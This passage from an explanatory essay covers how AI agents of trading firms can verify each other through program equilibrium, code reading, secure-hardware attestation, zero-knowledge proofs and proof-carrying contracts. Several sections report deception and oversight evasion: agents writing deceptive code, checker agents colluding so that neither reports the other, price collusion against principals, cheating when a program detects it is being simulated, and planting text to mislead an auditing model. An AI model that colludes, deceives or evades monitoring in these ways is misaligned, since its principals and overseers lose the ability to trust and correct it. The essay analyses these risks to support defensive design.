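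If both firms submit this program, the texts match and each firm gets 2. If the manufacturer submits anything else, the texts differ and the supplier's program defects, so the manufacturer gets 1 if its own program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Neither firm can gain by changing its program, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. In the ordinary game, the manufacturer can switch to defecting without changing the supplier's move, but here the switch changes the program's text, which makes the supplier's program defect too.

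A fraud can copy a conditional label and still cheat, but a program that cheats has a different text.

Tennenholtz extends the idea to other games and any number of players. Each player submits a program that plays the agreed move if all the texts match. If one player submits something different, the others' programs make whatever moves hurt that player most. This can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone.

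With exact matching, however, both programs defect if the supplier's programmers add a space or write the same rule in another programming language. A firm could add a list of other programs that it accepts, but the writers of any two cooperating programs would still have to anticipate each other, as *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) points out. Two firms that have never dealt with each other are unlikely to have done so.

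### Proving that the partner will cooperate

LaVictoire and colleagues wanted a program that responds to what its partner does, regardless of how the partner's code is written. Their "FairBot" searches for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. As long as its rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion, FairBot never cooperates with a partner that defects against it.

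Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this outcome is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove, so mutual defection also seems consistent with the rules. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 about systems of arithmetic that can express statements about their own proofs. If such a system can prove that a particular statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can also prove the statement itself.

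The argument for the two FairBots goes as follows:

1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If this statement had a proof, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true.
3. Step 2 follows from the code of the two programs, so the system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement itself.
5. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

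The two programs can be in different languages and use somewhat different rules of proof. But FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, so it gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore prefer "PrudentBot", which also requires a proof that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

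A real program can't search for proofs forever, but two FairBots that consider only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) confirms this with a computer-checked proof. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists how high the limit must be as an open problem.

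### Running the partner's program

A simpler idea is to run the partner's program and copy its move. But if both programs do this, each keeps running the other and neither ever finishes. In *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), Caspar Oesterheld solved this by adding randomness. With some small probability, say 5%, the program cooperates without running the partner's program. Otherwise it runs the partner's program with itself as the opponent and copies the resulting move.

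When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates without simulating the other. On average, the chain is 20 programs long. Each program further up the chain copies that move, so both sides cooperate every time. A partner that always defects gets 3 in 5% of meetings and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.1. A partner that cooperates with probability *p* averages 1.1 + 0.9*p*, so it does best by always cooperating.

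The method can be slow, as the forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* also mentions. Lowering the 5% to 1% leaves less for a cheat to gain but makes the average chain 100 programs long. If each program consults a language model for a minute, the two agents need well over an hour to decide. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) also shows that in other games, simulation can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can unless the players share a source of random numbers.

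A program that can detect when it is being simulated defeats this method, because it can cooperate in the simulation and cheat in the actual transaction.

### What language models make of each other's code

Reading unfamiliar code used to be so hard for programs that it wasn't worth trying. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' code. The top three ignored it and played randomly.

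Language models read code much better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or descriptive strategy names, and 84% of the time when random strings replaced nearly all the names in the code. Strategies that involved chance were harder to predict.

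An accuracy of 88% could be enough to support cooperation. If agents could judge their partners this accurately without giving up any payoff, and cooperated only with those they judged to be cooperators, they would earn more than defectors once they made up about 16% of the population, given the payoffs used here. However, the 239 strategies were not written to mislead readers, as a dishonest supplier's code would be.

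Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code and played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents then saw each other's code and wrote new programs, repeating this until each had written ten. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped.

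The agents instructed to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they often wrote code that seemed mainly intended to mislead, according to GPT-4o, which classified the programs. However, they did not substantially outperform their opponents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which the more successful kinds spread, an entirely cooperative population was stable, but so was an entirely deceptive one. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid and could take each other's, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over.

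The programs relied on their opponents' code most in the first game and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple strategies that responded to the opponent's past moves. Repetition alone can sustain cooperation, so the experiment doesn't show how much reading the code added.

### Strategies in plain English

Glass used nine strategies written in English instead of code, totaling about 500 words. In each round, one player, the "dictator", had 60 units and could share them equally with a recipient or keep them all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Each strategy played both roles against every strategy, including itself.

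In Glass's scoring, each extra unit is worth less the more a player already has, so sharing lowers the dictator's score by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. This makes it a donation game with a benefit about five times the cost, compared with twice the cost in the game used here. The table shows five of the nine strategies.

| Strategy | When it shares | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 59.1 |
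| Cooperation coalition | If the recipient is cooperative but doesn't share with everyone | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Generous | Always | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.4 |

Only Generous shared with Selfish. For each of the six strategies outside the top three, some other strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. When Glass varied the payoffs, conditional strategies prevailed whenever the recipient gained more from sharing than the dictator gave up. That includes the payoffs used here, where the recipient gained twice what the dictator gave up.

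Two of the best strategies, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry, took from each other. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards selfish agents, and Chivalry punishes anyone who takes from Generous. Both are willing to cooperate and both understood the other's rule correctly, so more transparency would not have helped.

When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its text, as cooperating and defecting seemed to be for the FairBots, but here no theorem settles which it does. Claude chose sharing because it read the strategy as cooperative in spirit. Other models mostly read the texts the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude on 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 on 78. But when others misread an agent's text, that agent loses 3.43 each time it misses out on a share, five times what a dictator loses by sharing.

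Glass's players could not lie about their strategies, because the model carried out the text as written. But a supplier could publish Mirror's text and give its agent different instructions. Unless someone makes sure that the published text controls the agent, it is just another label that any supplier can display.

### How much an agent has to see

Firms will rarely show each other everything, so Duclaux and colleagues studied programs with partial information. They chose eight simple programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects and a FairBot with a limit on the length of its proofs. Each program received the probability that its partner was each of the eight, instead of the partner's code.

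They define transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the partner's program that such information removes on average. At 0 the information reveals nothing about the partner's program, and at 1 it identifies the program exactly. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no questions, so a transparency of one third is equivalent to having the answer to one of them.

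Each program also had a level of caution, so that a program with a caution of 0.8 cooperated only if there was at least an 80% probability that its partner was one it would cooperate with if it could identify the partner. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium. In the middle column, programs were likely to confuse partners that behaved alike, and in the last column, partners whose code was similar.

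| Caution | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Full cooperation became possible abruptly as transparency rose. With information about behaviour and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but full cooperation was possible at 0.48. In simulations where successful programs spread, every population reached full cooperation when it was possible. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling.

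Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level, even full transparency, as it does with similarity scores and records.

The exact thresholds are unlikely to apply to commercial agents. They depend on the eight programs chosen and on the payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, which make cooperation more valuable than it is in the game used here. They also depend on the assumed answer to an unsettled question about the length of certain proofs. If the opposite answer is correct, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold.

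Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if both firms can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which here means mutual defection. For example, if the supplier lets the manufacturer see only how its agent answers a set of test questions, the supplier can change the agent's behaviour in every other situation without the manufacturer noticing.

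### When cooperation is collusion

Duclaux and colleagues wanted to know how to prevent cooperation. Developers sometimes have one AI agent check another's work and report any problems. If two agents check each other, each may gain by reporting the other, yet both may prefer that neither reports. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the developer wants the agents to defect by reporting each other. Since more transparency led to more cooperation in the experiments, Duclaux and colleagues suggest that developers control what such agents can learn about each other.

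Levine also warns that agents able to read each other's code may collude against their principals in ways people can't detect. The agents of two competing suppliers, for example, could keep prices high by reading each other's pricing programs, without exchanging messages that an investigator could find. A firm that opens its agent's code to a partner therefore has reason to let its own auditors inspect both programs.

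### Why weights are harder to read than a program

The programs in these studies are short, whereas an AI agent's behaviour depends on billions of weights. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, argue that feeding one network's weights into another takes too much computing power and that the weights have no clear meaning to the reader. Many different sets of weights can also produce the same behaviour. For example, swapping two units in a network, along with their connections, changes the file but not what the network does. A program that requires an exact match would therefore reject a network that behaves identically to its own.

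Proof doesn't currently solve this problem. Cooper and colleagues write that it may be difficult or impossible to prove things about a large neural network's output, which is one reason they study simulation. The manufacturer could run the supplier's model without understanding it, but only if the supplier handed over a copy. Levine notes that even the engineers who design such models can often follow a model's thinking only through the reasoning it writes out.

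Lin and colleagues propose having language models write short programs that act for them, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment. The manufacturer's agent might write a program that releases the payment under certain conditions, and the supplier's agent could read it before agreeing to the deal. No method can determine what every possible program will do, but the firms could agree to accept only simple ones. For physical goods, the code covers only part of the bargain, because a program can release a payment but can't ensure that the supplier packs the promised grade of component.

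### Inspection compared with labels

The table compares direct inspection with labels, including certificates and public records of past conduct.

| | Direct inspection | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single meetings | Can support cooperation if both sides can read each other | Can support cooperation only if a cheat would lose more by holding the label than it gains |
| Newcomers | Can cooperate at once if their code is readable | Need a certificate or time to build a record |
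| Third parties | Somebody must ensure that the code shown is the code that acts | An issuer must check the claim, or somebody must keep the record |
| Secrets | The firm reveals how its agent decides | The firm reveals a certified fact or its past deals |
| A better reader | Can find and exploit weaknesses | Gains little from reading a short mark more skilfully |

Newcomers benefit most from inspection, because partners that can read a newcomer's program have no reason to treat it worse than established agents while it builds a reputation. But partners have to read the program again after every update, whereas a firm's reputation can carry over from one version to the next.

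Agents that can read each other's code don't need anyone to vouch for their character, but they still depend on trust. In Tennenholtz's model, the computer that shows each program to the other also runs both. Two firms would have to agree on who operates that computer, or rely on secure hardware to attest which program is running. The operator's task is easier than a certifier's because it only has to run the programs, not judge whether they are honest.

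Protecting secrets is a reason to use labels, but the supplier could reveal less of its code by disclosing only a small program that decides whether to honour a deal once the firms have agreed on a price. That program has to control the final move, or the supplier could cheat through its hidden code without changing the program it disclosed.

Inspection also works badly if only one side can read. Suppose the manufacturer's agent can read the supplier's program, but not vice versa. The supplier's move then can't depend on the manufacturer's program, so the manufacturer does better by defecting whatever it reads. The supplier can foresee this, so it defects too, and both get 1, the same as if neither could read.

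If both agents can read code but one reads it better, the result depends on how the weaker reader decides. A program like FairBot defects when it can't find a proof that its partner will cooperate, so a weak version misses some deals worth 2 but never cooperates with a cheat. An agent that relies on a language model's judgement has no such protection. Even if it judges 88% of ordinary programs correctly, a cheat with a stronger model can study its mistakes and write a program that triggers one every time. A firm with a weaker model may therefore be safer relying on a good certificate than on its own reading of a stronger partner's code.

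## Proving facts about an agent without opening it

The supplier doesn't want to show the manufacturer its agent's code. Even if the supplier showed it, the manufacturer would need to know that the agent runs that code. Two computer security technologies can help. Secure hardware can sign evidence of which program it is running, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data.

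### Signed fingerprints from secure hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor. Other software on the same machine, including the operating system, can't read or change the program inside it. To prove to the manufacturer which program that is, the hardware produces an attestation:

1. The manufacturer's agent sends a nonce, as it does when it checks a credential.
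2. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the supplier's program, a short number that changes if anything in the program changes.
3. The hardware signs the fingerprint and the nonce with a secret key tied to the chip.
4. The manufacturer's agent checks the result.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks: that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the fingerprint is the expected one, and that the nonce is fresh.

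Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. With attestation, two firms could use it without sharing a computer. Each firm would run the program on its own secure hardware, and the program would cooperate if the partner's attestation showed the same fingerprint. A firm that swapped its program for a cheating one would change the fingerprint.

This works because both firms know what the program does. If the source code is public, anyone can build the program and compute its fingerprint. If the code is secret, the supplier has to tell the manufacturer which fingerprint to expect. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) points out that the manufacturer then learns only that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE". *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) likewise notes that attestation proves the identity of the code, not that the code is benign. A program that sends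 the cheaper grade to every small customer has just as valid a fingerprint as an honest one.

### An auditor inside the hardware

Imamura proposes auditing the secret code inside secure hardware as well:

1. The supplier gives its source code to an auditing program in a TEE. The auditor tests the code, and the hardware signs the verdict together with a fingerprint of the source code.
2. A building program in a TEE turns the same source code into the finished program. The hardware signs the fingerprints of both.
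3. The manufacturer checks that both statements contain the same source-code fingerprint, and that the supplier's agent is running the program that the builder produced.

The manufacturer never sees the code but knows that the running program came from code that received this verdict. It needs to inspect the auditor and the builder, so both must be public.

A language model's weights don't need a builder. The auditor could measure how well the model resists prompt injection, and a public server program could later report the fingerprint of the weights it has loaded. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that runs safety benchmarks in secure hardware and was tested on Llama 3.1. Imamura's more modest prototype checks a short program with an ordinary security scanner and signs the result.

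The auditor can also be a language model. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), the buyer writes questions, and a model inside the hardware answers them by searching the seller's private code. The manufacturer could ask whether the supplier's agent ever substitutes a cheaper grade, which no security scanner checks. But the answer is only as reliable as the auditing model, and a dishonest supplier could mislead that model by planting text in the code. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), an early proposal of this kind, offers only a "soft guarantee". If the agent's conduct depends on a language model's weights, the auditor also has to run that language model.

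As with credentials, a supplier can hide bad results, and it can repeat an audit until it gets a good one. If a dishonest agent has a 10% chance of passing a randomized audit, it has an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Imamura therefore advises buyers to specify the audit they require. For a randomized audit, the manufacturer should also choose the random numbers, after the supplier has committed to a fingerprint.

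Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack on secure hardware that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept traffic to the computer's memory and extract the signing keys of current chips. A supplier with such a key could sign any fingerprint or verdict it liked. Imamura therefore recommends running audits at a neutral host, such as a cloud provider, where neither firm has physical access to the machine.

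### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Often the manufacturer wants to know one fact about the supplier's data, not how its agent works. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that must show that a client's order is no larger than $10 million without revealing the actual amount, $7.35 million.

The agent first makes a commitment to the amount *v*, which works like a sealed envelope. It picks a random number *r* and publishes

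*C* = *vG* + *rH*,

where *G* and *H* are fixed public points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure whose points can be added together. The random number hides *v*, and in practice the agent can't find a different amount that gives the same *C*.

Next, the agent checking the order subtracts *C* from 10,000,000 × *G*. This gives it a commitment to 10,000,000 − *v*, the unused part of the limit, without knowing *v*.

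Finally, the trading agent proves that both hidden amounts are whole numbers from 0 to 2³² − 1. In the simplest method, it writes each amount in binary, commits to each of the 32 digits separately, and proves that every digit is 0 or 1. If the order were for $12.5 million, the unused part of the limit would be −$2.5 million. No string of 32 binary digits stands for a negative number, so the agent couldn't complete the proof.

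The simplest method took 749 milliseconds in Gopalakrishna's system and produced a 28-kilobyte proof. Bulletproofs, a more compact method, took 6.2 milliseconds to create a 608-byte proof and 1.0 millisecond to check it. Agents could therefore exchange such proofs during a negotiation.

The recipient doesn't have to trust the agent that makes the proof. An attacker who takes over an agent by prompt injection can make it write that an order is within the limit, but can't make it produce a valid proof of a false statement. Each proof includes a nonce and the order's reference, so an agent can't reuse it for another order. The agent must not be able to set the limit itself, because a hijacked agent would choose a looser one.

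Some information still leaks, because an observer can see who asks for which proof and when. A burst of order-limit proofs, for example, suggests that a firm is trading heavily. The common protocols for agents also have no place for a proof in their messages, though Gopalakrishna added one to A2A and to the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools.

### Valid proofs about false data

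The proof shows that the number in the envelope is within the limit, but not that it is the number in the firm's records. An agent with an order for $12.5 million could commit to $7.35 million and produce a valid proof. Gopalakrishna calls this the "source-integrity gap" and considers it a more serious limitation than the resources needed to produce a proof. Similarly, the supplier could use made-up figures to produce a valid proof that its carbon footprint is low.

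One remedy is to put the proving program next to the database, so that the agent never handles the number, and to have the database sign the commitment. Gopalakrishna also proposes running the proving program in secure hardware. The hardware signs the commitment, and the proof includes a fingerprint of this signed attestation, so nobody can combine a genuine attestation with a different proof. The recipient learns that the number is within the limit and which program supplied it.

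Gopalakrishna has tested this combination only with a software stand-in for the hardware, and the stand-in provides no security. A version on real hardware would also need an encrypted connection from the proving program directly to the database. Without one, the supplier could feed the program false data through the machine that hosts it.

Even a secure connection only shows where data came from. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report, whose user can verify which website the report came from but not whether it is raining. Similarly, a supplier that keeps its own emissions records can falsify them before proving anything about them. The manufacturer would do better to ask for a proof based on records the supplier doesn't control, such as a bank's, or on a credential signed by a laboratory the manufacturer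 trusts. With such a credential, the supplier could prove that its test score is above 0.7 without revealing the score, but the laboratory would still have to be honest.

### What it costs to prove what a model did

A zero-knowledge proof can also show that a particular program ran correctly, without secure hardware. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such proofs to identify agents. Each agent registers a commitment to its program on a blockchain and later proves that it is running that program. This detects a swapped program but, like a hardware fingerprint, doesn't show that the registered program is honest.

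The more computation a program does, the longer it takes to prove its run, and large language models do a great deal. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) reported that existing methods could handle models the size of GPT-2, an early language model, at 10 to 20 times the normal running time. According to Gopalakrishna, proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 15 minutes, some 145,000 times as long as the proof about the order. If the supplier's agent ran such a model 20 times during a negotiation, the proofs would take five hours. They would show that this model produced these answers, but not that the answers were true.

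For heavy computations, Imamura therefore prefers secure hardware, which runs existing programs almost unchanged and slows them only by a roughly constant factor. But both firms then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody has extracted the keys.

### Showing an invention without losing it

Proofs of single facts are also limited because the buyer has to know what to ask. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, imagine a buyer who wants a forklift and gets valid proof that the item on offer can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol. The item is an elephant, and the buyer hadn't thought to ask how much water it drinks. A proof can also reveal too much, since a rival who learns that a problem has a solution knows it is worth looking for one.

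Sellers of ideas face a well-known dilemma. Buyers won't pay for an invention they haven't seen, but once they have seen it, they don't need to pay. Stephenson and colleagues propose letting the buyer's agent see everything, but only inside secure hardware:

1. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget, and both firms' agents enter the hardware.
2. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and the two bargain over a price.
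3. If both accept, the hardware releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller.
4. If either refuses, the hardware deletes everything.

Suppose an invention is worth 10 with the buyer's investment, but only 4 if the seller develops it alone. Without protection, the buyer would take whatever the seller showed it, so the seller keeps the invention secret and gets 4, while the buyer gets 0. With the hardware, a deal creates an extra 6. Under the model's assumption that the agents split this equally, the seller gets 7 and the buyer 3. In general, if the seller could realise a fraction *α* of the value alone, it gets (1 + *α*)/2 of the full value, here 70%.

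The operator of the hardware may also be tempted to steal a valuable invention. The two firms can divide the secret among several operators so that no single operator can reconstruct it. Operators who collude to steal it then have to share the proceeds and are more likely to be caught. This protects inventions up to a certain value, which rises with the penalty for theft. If only 6 of the invention's value of 10 is safe to reveal, the seller can still show that part. It gets 70% of 6, or 4.2, plus the 1.6 that the hidden part is worth to it alone. The total is 5.8, compared with 4 if it keeps everything secret.

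Agents can make mistakes, but the budget limits how much the buyer's agent can overpay, and the seller's agent can refuse an offer that is too low. In one example, the seller's share is 60% and the most valuable invention is worth 1. Without a budget, the buyer stops profiting on average once payment errors can reach 0.4, but with a budget it still profits with errors of up to 0.6. Errors are random in the model, but a seller that learned to make a worthless invention look good to the buyer's agent would cause errors that always favoured the seller.

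In the prisoner's dilemma, the swap in step 3 removes the outcomes in which one side gets 3 and the other 0, because neither side can take without giving. The swap suits digital goods, such as designs and data. The supplier could sell the drawings for a component this way, but would still have to ship the component itself.

### Disclosing only to a committed partner

A firm may have an honest reason to keep quiet even when it could prove the truth. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses the example of two countries disputing territory. Country 1 offers a split, and Country 2 accepts or goes to war. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak.

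Suppose the territory is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1. A strong Country 2 has a 70% chance of winning and a weak one has 30%, so war is worth 0.6 to a strong Country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one. If Country 1 thinks there is only a 10% chance that its opponent is strong, its best offer is 0.2, which earns it 0.74 on average, compared with 0.4 if it offers 0.6. A strong Country 2 rejects the offer of 0.2 and they fight, although both would have preferred a split with 0.3 for Country 1 and 0.7 for Country 2.

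Country 2 could invite inspectors to confirm its strength, but it stays silent because the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences, which Country 1 could then attack. The supplier has a similar problem if the records that prove it can deliver on time also show how badly it needs the order.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each side submits a device, for example a computer program, that sees the other side's device before it decides what to reveal and what to do. If the other device is the agreed one, it reveals the secret and carries out the agreed deal, here a peaceful split without an attack on the weak point. Otherwise it punishes the other side and reveals nothing, because a side that knew the secret could often soften the punishment.

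DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could expect if the others punished it and kept their private information secret. This extends the results on programs that read each other's code to cases where the players also have private information. The proof assumes that the devices bind their owners and that nobody can disclose something false. DiGiovanni and Clifton write that current systems lack these abilities. Secure hardware could help bind the owners by running the devices, but whether the disclosures are true again depends on where the data come from.

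### Proving each action

Two proposals from 2026 don't try to establish anything about the agent. They require a proof for each thing it does.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, translates a rule into a formula that equals zero when an action obeys the rule and is positive when it doesn't. Take the rule "pay exactly 500, to supplier 3 or supplier 7". For a payment *p* to supplier *s*, the formula is

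(*p* − 500)² + (*s* − 3)²(*s* − 7)².

Adding two terms means "and", because a sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero. Multiplying them means "or", because a product is zero if either factor is. A payment of 500 to supplier 7 gives 0, while the same payment to supplier 5 gives 2² × 2² = 16. The agent can attach a short cryptographic proof that the result is zero, and can hide the payment details if necessary. The proof shows that the action obeys the rule as written, but Gabbay stresses that it doesn't show the rule is the right one. Gabbay outlines the method but doesn't build a complete system for agents.

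In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (October 2026), Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi go further and control the actions themselves. Two parties sign a contract in a formal language, and the agent that does the work runs inside a program called the Airlock. The agent can act on the outside world only through the Airlock's tools. Each time it wants to use one, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract under every outcome that the contract's description of the tool allows. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct. The untrusted agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, while the Airlock only has to check it, which is easy.

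In one example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may spend at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated 7 or higher out of 10 by a language model that both parties chose in advance. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee.

The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the agent can't prove that the hotel's rating is high enough. The agent asks for a rating, gets a 5, asks again and gets the same recorded 5. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock blocks that too. In both cases the agent can't prove that the action keeps to the contract, so the Airlock can block it without detecting the conflict of interest or the prompt injection. Once the agent proves that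 it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock pays the fee, and the family can't withhold it. If the agent hasn't finished after 30 days, the family gets a refund.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's terms hold throughout, even if the agent is malicious, but the proof rests on several assumptions. The parties must trust the proof checker and the Airlock's software, whose identity they can confirm by attestation. They must also trust the descriptions of what each tool can do. If a hotel cancels a confirmed booking and the description didn't allow for this, the contract's terms may be formally met even though the family has no room. The contract's wording also has to capture what the parties want, and the family has to accept the language model's choice of hotel. So far, the method covers one agent under one contract.

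The manufacturer and the supplier could use such a contract to hold the payment until an independent laboratory reports that the shipment is the promised grade. The manufacturer's agent couldn't then withhold the money on a pretext, and the supplier's agent couldn't collect it for the cheaper grade. Neither firm would have to know anything about the other's agent, but both would have to trust the laboratory.

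These works are theory and prototypes, and none of them measures whether agents with such tools reach more or better agreements. CCTI announced its launch on 9 November 2026, with a grant of £2.4 million, to explore this. It plans to develop ways to tie data to their sources, proofs that combine such data without disclosing them, and methods for agents to assess the evidence and negotiate. Its funder, ARIA, is also setting up a physical arena in the UK where agents will run small businesses, trade with each other and sell real products. The best teams will compete for a prize fund of several million pounds.
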